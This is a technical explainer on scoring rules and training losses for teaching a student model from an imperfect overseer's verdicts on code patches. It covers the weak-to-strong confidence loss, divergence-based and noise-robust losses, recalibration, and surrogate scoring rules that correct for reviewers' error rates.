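A proper rule gives a paid reviewer the highest expected payment for reporting their true probability, but it may not make careful work worthwhile. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) studies this problem with an expert who forecasts the toss of a biased coin. The expert initially considers every bias equally likely and can pay a small cost for each practice toss. More tosses improve the estimate, as running more tests might for a reviewer. To compare rules fairly, the paper scales them so that a perfectly informed expert earns the same average amount under each, and one who always says 1/2 earns nothing.

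As the cost of a toss approaches zero, the expert's average error becomes proportional to the fourth root of that cost, multiplied by an index,

∫₀¹ (x(1 − x)/w(x))^(1/4) dx,

where w is the threshold weight of the scaled rule. The index is about 0.260 for the logarithmic rule, 0.279 for the Brier rule and 0.296 for the spherical rule. The logarithmic rule therefore elicits the most precise forecasts of the three, but the expert's error is only 7% larger under the Brier rule. Because of the fourth root, a developer would have to raise Brier payments by about 32% to make up that difference, and would have to pay 16 times as much to halve the error under any of the rules. These figures assume that each check adds independent evidence, which isn't true of a reviewer who keeps rereading the same code.

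Reviewers also have to understand their scores to learn from them. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes the design of an app in which people practice giving probabilities and see a score after each answer. Users expected points for being right, a deduction for being wrong and zero for saying 50%. The standard quadratic score, on which higher is better, instead gives half a point for saying 50% and a small positive score to someone who gave the right answer only a 30% chance. Greenberg also wants scores to have upper and lower limits, so that one terrible forecast can't make the rest of a user's practice seem pointless.

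Some of these problems are easy to fix. Subtracting half a point from every quadratic score makes 50% worth zero and leaves the rule strictly proper. A fully confident user then gains 0.5 points for a right answer and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. Greenberg would give up properness where it conflicts with ease of learning, but he bases this on experience with users and some speculation about how quickly people process rewards, not on a controlled comparison of learning under different rules. Giving up properness is also risky when reviewers' reports will train a student, because any habit of exaggeration they pick up from the practice scores will end up in the labels.

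## Can an improper rule be the better choice?

Greenberg would give up properness to help people learn. The argument for using an improper rule to train a student is that it could make the student more accurate. If the student has learned from earlier training that the reviewer is wrong about some patches, fitting the reviewer's average report, m(x), replaces that knowledge with the reviewer's mistakes. A rule that departs from that average might preserve the knowledge.

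### The weak-to-strong experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known loss of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned a small language model on true labels and used it as the overseer for a larger one.

The researchers also trained the larger model on true labels to find out how well it could do. They then measured how much of the gap between the overseer's accuracy and this ceiling the larger model recovered when trained on the overseer's labels. If the overseer is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a larger model that reaches 75% has recovered half of the gap. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

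| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Method that helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text datasets, as yes-no questions | Over 20% even with very weak overseers, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest overseers, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
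| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings |

Students nearly always outperformed their overseers, but they also copied some of their mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the overseer's labels more closely. On the text datasets, Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for agreeing with itself. Let r be the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and let λ be a weight between 0 and 1. The confidence loss is

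(1 − λ)·CE(q, p) + λ·CE(r, p),

where CE(q, p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) is the usual cross-entropy with q as the label. The weight λ rose from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

With the smallest overseer and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovered gap from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made students less likely to repeat the overseer's mistakes. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and on some datasets it didn't help or made results worse. These results all concern accuracy. The study describes the overseers' labels as typically well calibrated but doesn't report the students' calibration.

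### What the confidence loss does to a probability

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the two terms combine into one, CE((1 − λ)q + λr, p). The student therefore moves toward

(1 − λ)q + λr.

Suppose λ is 0.5, the student rounds at 1/2, and the reviewer says 0.6. If the student's probability is above 1/2, then r = 1 and the target is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. If it is below 1/2, then r = 0 and the target is 0.3. Both answers are stable, since 0.8 rounds to 1 and 0.3 rounds to 0. The loss is lower at 0.8 (0.50) than at 0.3 (0.61), but a student that starts below 1/2 won't reach 0.8 by gradient descent, because every small step moves it toward 0.3. If the reviewer's reports vary, m(x) replaces q.

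At λ = 0.5, no report strictly between 0 and 1 can move such a student across 1/2. A reviewer who gives a patch 0.1 because of a security hole can lower a confident student's probability only to 0.55. The overseer has the best chance of changing the student's answer at the start of training, when λ is small. At λ = 0.25, a report above 2/3 can move a student from below 1/2 to above it. What the student learns from other patches can also change its answer. At λ = 0.75, the reviewer's 0.6 becomes 0.9 or 0.15, and a student trained to convergence can't output any probability between 0.25 and 0.75.

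The student's evidence determines only which side of 1/2 it is on. The number it states then depends on q and λ, so it is calibrated only by coincidence. Suppose 60% of patches are correct and the reviewer, who can't tell them apart, gives each one 0.6. That reviewer is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.240, and so does a student that trains on the labels with a proper rule. With the confidence loss at λ = 0.5, the result depends on how often the student's initial leaning is right (equally often for correct and wrong patches):

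| Leaning is right | Share correct when student says 0.8 | Share correct when student says 0.3 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| 75% | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.025 | 0.183 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.142 | 0.109 |

Every student in the table gives the same two numbers, which are too extreme for the first student, about right for the second and too cautious for the third. The confidence loss beats the proper rule on the Brier score when the leaning is right more than about 63% of the time. A well-informed student can therefore gain a lot from an improper loss, even though its calibration gets worse.

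The rounding also assumes a base rate of one half, because Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch of 32 examples rounded to 1. That suited their balanced datasets, but if 29 of 32 patches were correct, it would push at least 13 correct patches toward 0. When the classes aren't balanced, they advise estimating the share to round to 1 from the overseer's predictions.

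They also tried a target proportional to the product of the overseer's and the student's probabilities. The target's log-odds are the sum of the overseer's and the student's log-odds, so any report above 1/2 keeps pushing the student toward 1, and any report below 1/2 keeps pushing it toward 0. This loss beat ordinary training on two text tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss. Replacing the product with the geometric mean gave no improvement, likely because the target's log-odds are then the average of the two, so the student stops moving only when it matches the overseer.

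### Later tests of the confidence loss

Xu and colleagues compared five losses on two datasets of paired chatbot responses, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. They used six overseer–student pairs from the GPT-2 and Qwen families, with up to 14 billion parameters. These are the average test accuracies over the six pairs, in percent:

| Loss | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
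| Cross-entropy | 95.23 | 67.36 |
| Confidence loss | 95.15 | 67.96 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.93 | 68.03 |
| Weighted sum of cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy | 95.31 | 68.65 |
| Reverse for unsure labels, ordinary for the rest | 95.54 | 68.38 |

The confidence loss did worse than cross-entropy for five of the six pairs on harmlessness, but better for all six on helpfulness, by 0.04 to 1.7 points. These gains are much smaller than the jump in the GPT-4 experiments, but the capability gaps were also much smaller, and the original study found little or no benefit for small gaps. The improper losses helped more on the harder dataset, where the overseer was probably less sure of its labels.

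The loss in the last row, which Xu and colleagues designed, beat cross-entropy for all twelve combinations of pair and dataset. It applies reverse cross-entropy to the overseer's least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy to the others. This is reasonable for accuracy, but with enough training it would make the student most certain where the overseer was least certain. Reverse cross-entropy drives a flexible student to 0 or 1, so with a cutoff of 0.8, a report of 0.6 would become 1 while a report of 0.95 would stay at 0.95.

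To test robustness to an unsure overseer, the researchers also shrank every label toward 1/2, in the most extreme case turning a label of 1 into 0.5005. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate, while those trained with ordinary cross-entropy got much worse. But this shrinking never moves a label across 1/2, so the test favors a loss that depends mainly on which side of 1/2 the label is on. A real overseer who reports 0.5005 usually doesn't know the answer, and a student gains nothing by treating that report as a definite yes.

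### Reverse KL and other divergences

In their study of reverse KL, Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia students on the same two kinds of preference data. Each student trained once on 4,000 examples labeled by overseers, and the researchers averaged accuracy over three runs. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12. Adding the confidence term gave a modest further gain.

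The theory for reverse KL doesn't fully explain these results. The argument about unlikely answers doesn't apply to tasks with only two answers, and with a single consistent overseer, both divergences have the same minimum for a flexible student. The difference probably arises during training, before the student reaches that minimum. When the student is at 0.5, the gradient on its log-odds is about 5 times as large for a report of 0.99 as for a report of 0.6 under forward KL, and about 11 times as large under reverse KL. A student that trains only briefly therefore benefits from reverse KL if the overseer's confident reports are more often right. However, the researchers warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the overseer's biases.

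Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, extended the comparison to six divergences, again with GPT-2 models. They added noise by replacing the overseer's q with 1 − q for a random share of the training examples. Without added noise, the losses performed about equally, with a slight advantage for reverse KL and for the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of forward and reverse KL. When they inverted 10 to 40% of the labels, the squared Hellinger distance was the most robust, sometimes by as much as 3 points over the next best loss. That distance is

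(√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))².

Random inversions at these rates leave the average label on the same side of 1/2. If the overseer assigns a probability of 0.9 and training inverts 30% of the labels, a flexible student with unlimited data learns 0.66 under forward KL, 0.69 under the Hellinger distance and 0.71 under reverse KL. All three values are on the correct side of 1/2, so the differences in accuracy must come from limited data or limited training. An overseer's real mistakes are also less random than these inversions.

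At 50% noise, q and 1 − q are equally common, so the average label is 1/2 for every input and there is nothing to learn from the labels. The study highlights two divergences that each beat cross-entropy in 10 of 12 settings at this noise level. But their accuracies on harmlessness were only 31 to 45%, which is worse than guessing, so these results aren't useful evidence of robustness.

Both studies' main results measure accuracy, not calibration error. Yao and colleagues did measure calibration in earlier experiments, but those used only forward KL. We don't know whether improper losses would have improved or worsened the students' calibration.

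### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Researchers who train models on unreliable yes-no labels have developed losses that are less sensitive to mistakes. The simplest is absolute error, the linear rule from the first section. Its two losses always add up to 1, since S(p, 1) + S(p, 0) = (1 − p) + p. Suppose each label is wrong with probability f, regardless of the patch. The expected loss is then

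(1 − f)·S(p, y) + f·(1 − S(p, y)) = (1 − 2f)·S(p, y) + f.

As long as f is below 1/2, this is the clean loss times a positive number, plus a constant. The best student under noisy labels is therefore also the best under clean ones, even if its capacity is limited. The logarithmic rule lacks this property. With f = 0.3, a flexible student that should assign a probability of 0.9 learns to assign 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which is still on the correct side of 1/2 but too low.

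Generalized cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018, is a compromise between the two. Its loss is (1 − pᵏ)/k when y = 1 and (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k when y = 0. As k approaches 0 it becomes the logarithmic rule, and at k = 1 it is absolute error. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(η/(1 − η))/(1 − k).

Setting k = 0.5 therefore doubles the log-odds, as the overconfident overseer in the second section does. On yes-no labels, the Hellinger distance is the same loss as generalized cross-entropy with k = 0.5, so it also doubles the log-odds.

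Focal loss distorts probabilities in the opposite direction. It multiplies the logarithmic loss by (1 − p)^γ when y = 1 and by p^γ when y = 0, so that training concentrates on cases the student finds difficult. Once the student is fairly confident, it gains little from becoming more so. With unlimited clean labels, a flexible student would learn:

| Loss | True probability 0.6 | True probability 0.7 | True probability 0.9 |
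|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, k = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, k = 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minimizing any loss in the table puts the prediction on the correct side of 1/2. With overseer labels, the overseer's average, m(x), replaces the true probability, so the prediction is on the correct side only if m(x) is. The guarantee for absolute error also requires mistakes to be equally common in both directions. Shen and colleagues' AI reviewers accepted 59% of wrong patches and 91% of correct ones. If those rates held for every patch, even a patch certain to be wrong would usually pass review, so absolute error would teach the student to predict 1 for all of them. The logarithmic rule would teach it probabilities between 0.59 and 0.91, which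 are too high for most patches but still rank them correctly.

Robust losses seem to have helped little in weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues tried generalized cross-entropy and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy, although they didn't tune it carefully. They point out that a weak model's errors depend on the input, which makes them much harder to handle than uniform noise.

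Real networks may also end up far from the probabilities in the table. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compares image classifiers trained on limited sets of true labels. The classifiers were overconfident in their high-confidence predictions when trained with either proper rule (cross-entropy or Brier), generalized cross-entropy, absolute error, or even focal loss, which should make a student underconfident. Networks that fit a small training set too closely tend to be overconfident, and this effect can outweigh the choice of loss. In one setting, focal loss gave the lowest calibration error but reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. Its bias toward underconfidence probably offset some of the overconfidence caused by overfitting.

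### When is the student right to disagree?

An improper loss that protects the student's judgments raises accuracy only if the student is right more often than the overseer when they disagree. Suppose they reach opposite verdicts on a share d of the patches, and the student is right about a share s of those. The student's accuracy is then the overseer's accuracy plus d(2s − 1). With a 70% accurate reviewer and disagreement on 20% of patches, the student is 80% accurate if s is 75%, but only 66% accurate if s is 40%. A developer can estimate s by getting clean labels for a sample of the disagreements. With 50 labels, the estimate is typically off by 6 or 7 percentage points.

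A student may start out less accurate than its overseer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could train on a 70% accurate overseer's labels and reach 75%. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has learned things the other hasn't. A loss that lets the student ignore the overseer's labels too early could keep the student from learning the overseer's part of that knowledge.

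The pattern of the overseer's errors also matters. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues made equally accurate sets of labels with different kinds of mistakes, and the students' results varied widely. Students could average out random mistakes and do much better than the labels, but they copied mistakes much sooner when these followed a pattern that was easy to learn, such as being wrong about the longest prompts.

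The most worrying result came from a test in which the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the overseer's verdict to each prompt. The average share of the gap that students recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but it lost most of its advantage.

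This test matters because a highly capable model will probably be good at predicting what people think. If the student's first answer already predicts the reviewer's verdict, the confidence loss reinforces the reviewer's mistakes. For example, if the reviewer rates a wrong patch at 0.6, the student ends up rating it at 0.8. In the main experiments, larger students copied the overseer's errors less than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But those students hadn't learned to imitate small language models during pretraining, whereas today's models learn to imitate people from vast amounts of human writing.

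### Restoring probabilities afterwards

A developer might accept distorted probabilities during training and correct them later with a few clean labels. This works only if the student still gives different outputs for cases with different true probabilities. Generalized cross-entropy with k below 1 multiplies log-odds by 1/(1 − k), so if training has converged, multiplying the student's log-odds by 1 − k undoes the distortion without any clean labels. The distortion from absolute error can't be undone, because 0.6 and 0.95 both become 1. If half of the patches had a true probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.95, recalibration could at best assign 0.775 to all of them. The Brier score would then be 0.174, compared with 0.144 for a student that still distinguished the two groups.

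With the confidence loss, undoing the formula turns both 0.8 and 0.3 back into 0.6, the reviewer's report, which removes exactly what the student added. The developer needs outcomes to find out how informative the student's leaning is. For the student in the earlier table whose leaning was right 90% of the time, the correct replacements for 0.8 and 0.3 are 0.93 and 0.14. With 100 clean labels, the observed frequencies would typically be off by about 0.03 and 0.05. Temperature scaling would also work well for this student, since doubling the log-odds gives 0.94 and 0.16. Temperature scaling would fail for the student whose leaning was right only 60% of the time, because 0.3 has to become 0.5 and no rescaling of the log-odds can move a probability from below 1/2 up to 1/2. That student's log-odds need an added constant as well as a factor.

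The confidence loss can even put patches in the wrong order. At λ = 0.5, a patch that the reviewer rates at 0.9 and the student doubts gets a forecast of 0.45, while one that the reviewer rates at 0.1 and the student favors gets 0.55. If the reviewer is the better judge, the first patch is more likely to be correct, although its forecast is lower. The usual recalibration methods can't fix this because they preserve the order of the forecasts. A method that estimates a separate frequency for each range of forecasts can fix it but needs more labels.

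Some evidence suggests that clean labels are useful after weak supervision, although it concerns accuracy. On a subset of the text datasets, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a linear classifier on a large model's internal activations. The classifier was 72% accurate when the model had not been fine-tuned and 78% accurate when the model had first trained on the weak overseer's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the model. However, the classifier needed true labels for the task itself, and a developer may have those only for patches that are easy to check. A correction fitted to those patches could be wrong for difficult ones, where the student's disagreements with the reviewer matter most.

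## How can a score be corrected for the overseer's errors?

A developer who knows how often the overseer is wrong can build that knowledge into the score, so that a student trained on flawed verdicts still learns the true probability. Suppose the reviewer only passes or fails each patch. Let z be the verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The miss rate e1 is the share of correct patches that the reviewer fails, and the false-alarm rate e0 is the share of wrong patches that the reviewer passes. (Since y = 1 means "correct", letting a bug through counts as a false alarm.)

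If these rates are the same for every kind of patch, a patch with true probability η passes with probability

m = η(1 − e1) + (1 − η)e0 = e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)η.

A student trained on the verdicts with a strictly proper rule learns m. If e1 = 0.2 and e0 = 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73. The student assigns only 0.8 to a patch that is certain to be correct, and 0.1 to one that is certain to be wrong. The order of the patches is still right, so a team with a merge threshold of 0.9 could lower it to 0.73. But anyone who needs the probabilities themselves has to remove the distortion. Unlike the robust losses in the previous section, the correction methods preserve probabilities and allow the two error rates to differ, but the developer has to know the rates.

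### Faulty weather observations

Meteorologists met this problem when they checked forecasts against unreliable observations, such as reports of tornadoes or of ice on aircraft. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that proper rules then favor good forecasts of the observations, and so can favor the forecaster who is worse at predicting the truth. In the example above, a student who correctly says 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.226 against the reviewer's verdicts, while one who says 0.73 has 0.197. Against true outcomes, the first student does better, with 0.090 compared with 0.119 for the second. Ferro also warns that changes in the quality of observations can hide real changes in the forecasts. For example, a student could improve while its score got worse because a less careful reviewer had taken over.

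Ferro's solution is a class of error-corrected rules. Under each rule, a forecast's average score over the possible observations, given the truth, equals the score it would have received against the truth. To construct one, the developer needs to know how observations depend on the truth, which for verdicts means knowing e0 and e1.

Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, reverse the direction. They start from the observation and average the ordinary score over what the truth might be. For a verdict z, their score is

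P(y = 1 | z)·S(p, 1) + P(y = 0 | z)·S(p, 0).

When η = 0.9, a patch that passes has a 98.6% chance of being correct, and one that fails still has a 66.7% chance. The score has the right average. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018), an earlier version of the work, proves that the score's variance is never higher than that of Ferro's score.

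In a test on a month of hourly wind speeds at a station in Wisconsin, a weather model's average logarithmic score was 1.97 against the raw measurements and 1.81 with the correction, compared with an ideal value of 1.76. The spread of the scores also fell, from 1.52 to 1.15. However, nobody observed the true wind speed, so the correction and the ideal value both rely on a fitted distribution of it, and the result depends on how good that fit is.

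This requirement makes the method hard to use in training, because the distribution of the truth is η(x), which the student is supposed to learn. A developer could use the base rate instead. If 60% of all patches are correct, a patch that passes is then given a 92% chance of being correct and a patch that fails a 25% chance, whatever the patch looks like. For patches with η = 0.9, the student would learn 0.73 × 0.92 + 0.27 × 0.25 = 0.74, which is hardly closer to 0.9 than the uncorrected 0.73.

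### Adding the noise to the student's forecast

*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) gives a general method for making improper rules proper, which yields a correction that doesn't require η. When a forecaster states a probability p, the method scores p* instead, where p* is the statement with the lowest expected loss under the improper rule for someone who believes p. The forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating, because p* already includes any exaggeration that would lower the expected loss. Applying the method to the linear rule, for example, gives plain accuracy. The method fails for rules under which no statement minimizes the expected loss.

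Scoring against flawed verdicts is improper in this sense, since the best statement for a belief of 0.9 is 0.73. The fix is to convert the student's p into the probability of a pass before scoring it:

loss = S(e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p, z).

A strictly proper rule has its lowest expected loss when the converted probability equals m, which happens only at p = η, unless e0 + e1 = 1. Machine-learning researchers call this method forward correction. Brehmer and Gneiting likewise suggest adding the noise to the forecast before comparing it with a weather observation that has known random errors. They refer to Ferro for the drawbacks.

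The resulting score still depends on the reviewer. A perfect student has an expected Brier score of 0.197 instead of 0.090, and the extra loss from any mistake is multiplied by (1 − e0 − e1)² = 0.49. This doesn't matter for training a student, but it rules out comparing students whose patches went to different reviewers. According to 2007 workshop slides from ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting center, adding observation error to a forecast treats that error as the forecast's own and lowers the forecast's resolution. The alternative is to attribute the error to the observation.

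### Removing the noise from the score

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, take that alternative. They leave the student's forecast alone and reweight the two possible scores:

- After a pass: [(1 − e0)·S(p, 1) − e1·S(p, 0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)
- After a fail: [(1 − e1)·S(p, 0) − e0·S(p, 1)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

They call this a surrogate scoring rule and adapted it from backward correction, a method for training classifiers with noisy labels. It meets Ferro's condition for an error-corrected rule.

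To check the algebra, suppose the patch is correct. It passes with probability 1 − e1 and fails with probability e1. Leaving out the common denominator, the expected score is

(1 − e1)[(1 − e0)·S(p, 1) − e1·S(p, 0)] + e1[(1 − e1)·S(p, 0) − e0·S(p, 1)].

The two terms with S(p, 0) cancel, leaving S(p, 1) multiplied by (1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e0e1, which equals 1 − e0 − e1. Dividing by the denominator gives S(p, 1), the score the student would have received against the true outcome. The same steps give S(p, 0) for a wrong patch.

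Backward correction amounts to training on the soft label (z − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1), which in the example is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. These labels average exactly η, though they aren't themselves probabilities. With the logarithmic rule, the loss after a pass is −1.29 log p + 0.29 log(1 − p), which falls without limit as p approaches 1. A student flexible enough to fit individual patches can therefore drive its training loss toward minus infinity by becoming certain about every patch that passed. This can't happen with the Brier rule, or with forward correction under either rule as long as both error rates are above zero.

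The table compares the methods for a student who correctly says 0.9, using the Brier rule:

| Scored against | Average score | Standard deviation for one patch |
|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 0.090 | 0.24 |
| Verdicts, uncorrected | 0.226 | 0.36 |
| Verdicts, forward correction | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| Verdicts, surrogate rule | 0.090 | 0.51 |
| Verdicts, Bessac and Naveau's score (requires η) | 0.090 | 0.11 |

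### The cost of correcting

The surrogate rule has the right average but a large spread. Dividing by 1 − e0 − e1 multiplies the variance of the uncorrected score by 1/(1 − e0 − e1)², which is about 2 in the example. The resulting variance is about 4.5 times what it would be with true outcomes, because the verdicts also vary more than the outcomes do. A flexible student needs about 4.5 times as many verdicts as clean labels to learn the example's 0.9 equally well. Forward correction doesn't reduce that number, because its scores have a smaller spread in the table but also differ less between good and bad forecasts.

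Correction increases the variance much more when reviewers are less reliable. The AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested passed wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews and failed correct ones in 27 of 315, so 1 − e0 − e1 is 0.328. Correction then multiplies the variance of the uncorrected score by about 9.3, and a student would need almost 11 verdicts to replace one clean label when η = 0.9.

The result is also sensitive to the assumed error rates. Rearranging the formula for m gives η = (m − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1). If the developer assumes that e1 is 0.1 when it is 0.2, the student learns to report 0.63/0.8 = 0.79 instead of 0.90. The formula gives 1.05 if the developer assumes 0.3, so the student learns to report 1. For a developer worried about overconfidence, overestimating the reviewer's error rates is therefore worse than underestimating them.

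The obvious way to estimate the error rates is to compare verdicts with clean labels. Pocernich, in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, did this for pilots' reports of icing, using data from specially equipped research aircraft as the standard. Pocernich matched reports with flights in the way that produced the most agreement, which probably makes the pilots look somewhat too reliable. In code review, estimating the rates from 100 correct and 100 wrong patches with clean labels would leave a typical error of 0.04 in e1 and 0.03 in e0. The corrected 0.9 would typically be off by about 0.05, and collecting more verdicts without clean labels wouldn't reduce that error.

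### Estimating error rates without clean labels

Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the rates from agreement among overseers. Suppose three reviewers judge each patch, and let π be the unknown share of correct patches. The chances that one, two and three randomly chosen reviewers all pass a patch are

c₁ = π(1 − e1) + (1 − π)e0
c₂ = π(1 − e1)² + (1 − π)e0²
c₃ = π(1 − e1)³ + (1 − π)e0³.

The developer can count all three and solve for the three unknowns. If the counts are 52%, 38.8% and 30.76%, then 60% of the patches belong to a group that passes 80% of the time, and the other 40% to a group that passes 10% of the time. The developer can't tell from the counts which group is the correct one without another piece of information, such as that more than half of the patches are correct. Liu and Chen prove that agreement among four or more reviewers would add no information.

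The squares and cubes are valid only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent given the truth. Each reviewer's error rates must also be the same for all patches, but they can differ between reviewers. With many reviewers and patches, the estimates then converge on the true average rates.

The method fails when all the reviewers miss the same kind of fault, and the data don't reveal the failure. Suppose 60% of patches are correct, 30% have ordinary faults, and 10% fail on empty input, which no reviewer checks. The reviewers pass 80% of the correct patches, 10% of those with ordinary faults, and 80% of those that fail on empty input. The pattern of agreement among them is the same as if 70% of patches were correct, with e1 = 0.2 and e0 = 0.1, but the real e0 is 0.275. The correction also makes the student more wrong about the patches that fail on empty input, raising its probability that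 they are correct from 0.8 to 1.

Liu and Chen tested their estimates on seven sets of yes-no questions that people had answered. The last two columns of the table contain 1 − e0 − e1, the number by which the correction divides:

| Questions | True e1, e0 | Estimated e1, e0 | True divisor | Estimated divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals (a) | 0.53, 0.23 | 0.51, 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| State capitals (b) | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
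| State capitals (c) | 0.49, 0.15 | 0.47, 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| General knowledge | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Skin lesions | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.13, 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Art prices (a) | 0.26, 0.67 | 0.23, 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Art prices (b) | 0.13, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The method correctly detected that people were wrong more often than right about one class of artworks. But none of its estimated error rates is above the true rate, and several are far below it. Shared misconceptions are a likely reason, since the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy and people who make the same mistake agree with each other. On general knowledge, the correction would divide by 0.34 instead of the 0.06 that the true rates give, so it would be much too weak.

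The estimates were more useful for scoring the participants. Surrogate Brier scores, calculated without the answers, had mean squared errors of 0.002 to 0.02, so a participant's score was typically off by 0.04 to 0.14. The 0.14 error, for skin lesions, is large, given that always answering 50% produces a score of 0.25. In a forecasting competition with more than 1,000 participants and over 100 geopolitical events, the surrogate scores roughly matched the true ones.

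Finding the best overseers requires less precision than correcting their labels. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, ranked forecasters by surrogate scores and by four other measures that rely only on other people's reports. They then averaged the forecasts of the top 10%, or of the top ten people in smaller groups. On 14 datasets, this was more consistently accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts, and the choice among the five measures made no significant difference. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using surrogate scores in a similar way, to give better forecasters more weight when people judge scientific claims. A developer could use such scores to decide which reviewers should label the training data, though a ranking based on agreement won't reveal a fault that all the reviewers overlook.

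### Recalibrating stated probabilities

An overseer who states probabilities has no single miss rate or false-alarm rate, so developers usually recalibrate the reports before training. They collect clean labels for a sample of patches, find how often the patches given each reported probability were correct, and replace that probability with that frequency throughout the training data. For the reviewer in the first section who judged 100 patches, a report of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

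With only 40 patches in that group, the 0.75 is typically off by about 0.07. A smoother correction needs fewer labels. For example, the developer can fit two numbers, a and b, and change each report's log-odds L to a + bL. For the overseer who doubles the log-odds, the right values are a = 0 and b = 1/2. Weather forecasters recalibrate their models in a similar way. *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (Siegert, Sansom and Williams, 2015) deals with the uncertainty in the fitted numbers.

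The developer should apply this correction before the student averages the reports. Suppose the overseer can distinguish two equally common kinds of patches that look the same to the student, with true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. If the overseer doubles the log-odds, it reports 0.5 and 0.988. Halving the log-odds of each report restores 0.5 and 0.9, and the student learns the correct average, 0.7. A student trained on the raw reports learns 0.744, and halving its log-odds afterwards gives 0.63. Correcting the student's output would therefore require a different correction, and more clean labels to fit it.

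### Errors that depend on the input

Recalibration and noise correction rest on different assumptions, and can give different answers from the same data. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example with signals A and B passes a patch whenever A is positive. The results depend on whether the student's signal, B, is independent evidence about the patch or only a clue to A:

| When B is positive | B is independent evidence | B is only a clue to A |
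|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Share of patches that pass | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Student trained on calibrated reports | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Student trained on verdicts, corrected with e0 = e1 = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Noise correction is right when B is independent evidence, and recalibration is right when B is a clue to A. Noise correction assumes that the reviewer's errors depend only on whether the patch is correct. When B is independent evidence, the reviewer passes 20% of wrong patches whether B is positive or negative. When B is a clue to A, the reviewer passes 35% of wrong patches if B is positive and 11% if B is negative, so the assumption is false. A developer can look for this difference in a clean sample, and about 50 wrong patches with B positive and 50 with B negative would usually reveal it.

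Real overseers probably fall between these cases, since some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose easy and hard patches both have a 60% chance of being correct. The reviewer's e1 and e0 are 0.05 and 0.02 for easy patches but 0.35 and 0.18 for hard ones, so their averages are again 0.2 and 0.1. The easy patches pass 58% of the time and the hard ones 46%. Correcting both with the average rates gives 0.68 and 0.52. Both should be 0.60, so the correction has widened a gap that shouldn't exist from 0.12 to 0.17. A correction with constant rates divides every such gap by 1 − e0 − e1. At the rates that Shen and colleagues found, it would triple them.

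Liu and Chen argue that constant rates are a reasonable approximation and leave varying rates and correlated errors to future work. A developer can estimate separate rates for groups of patches, such as short and long ones, but each group needs its own clean labels for both correct and wrong patches. Estimating the reviewer's error rates saves labels only if those rates vary less from patch to patch than η does. If every kind of patch needed its own error rates, the clean labels needed to estimate them would be enough to estimate η directly.

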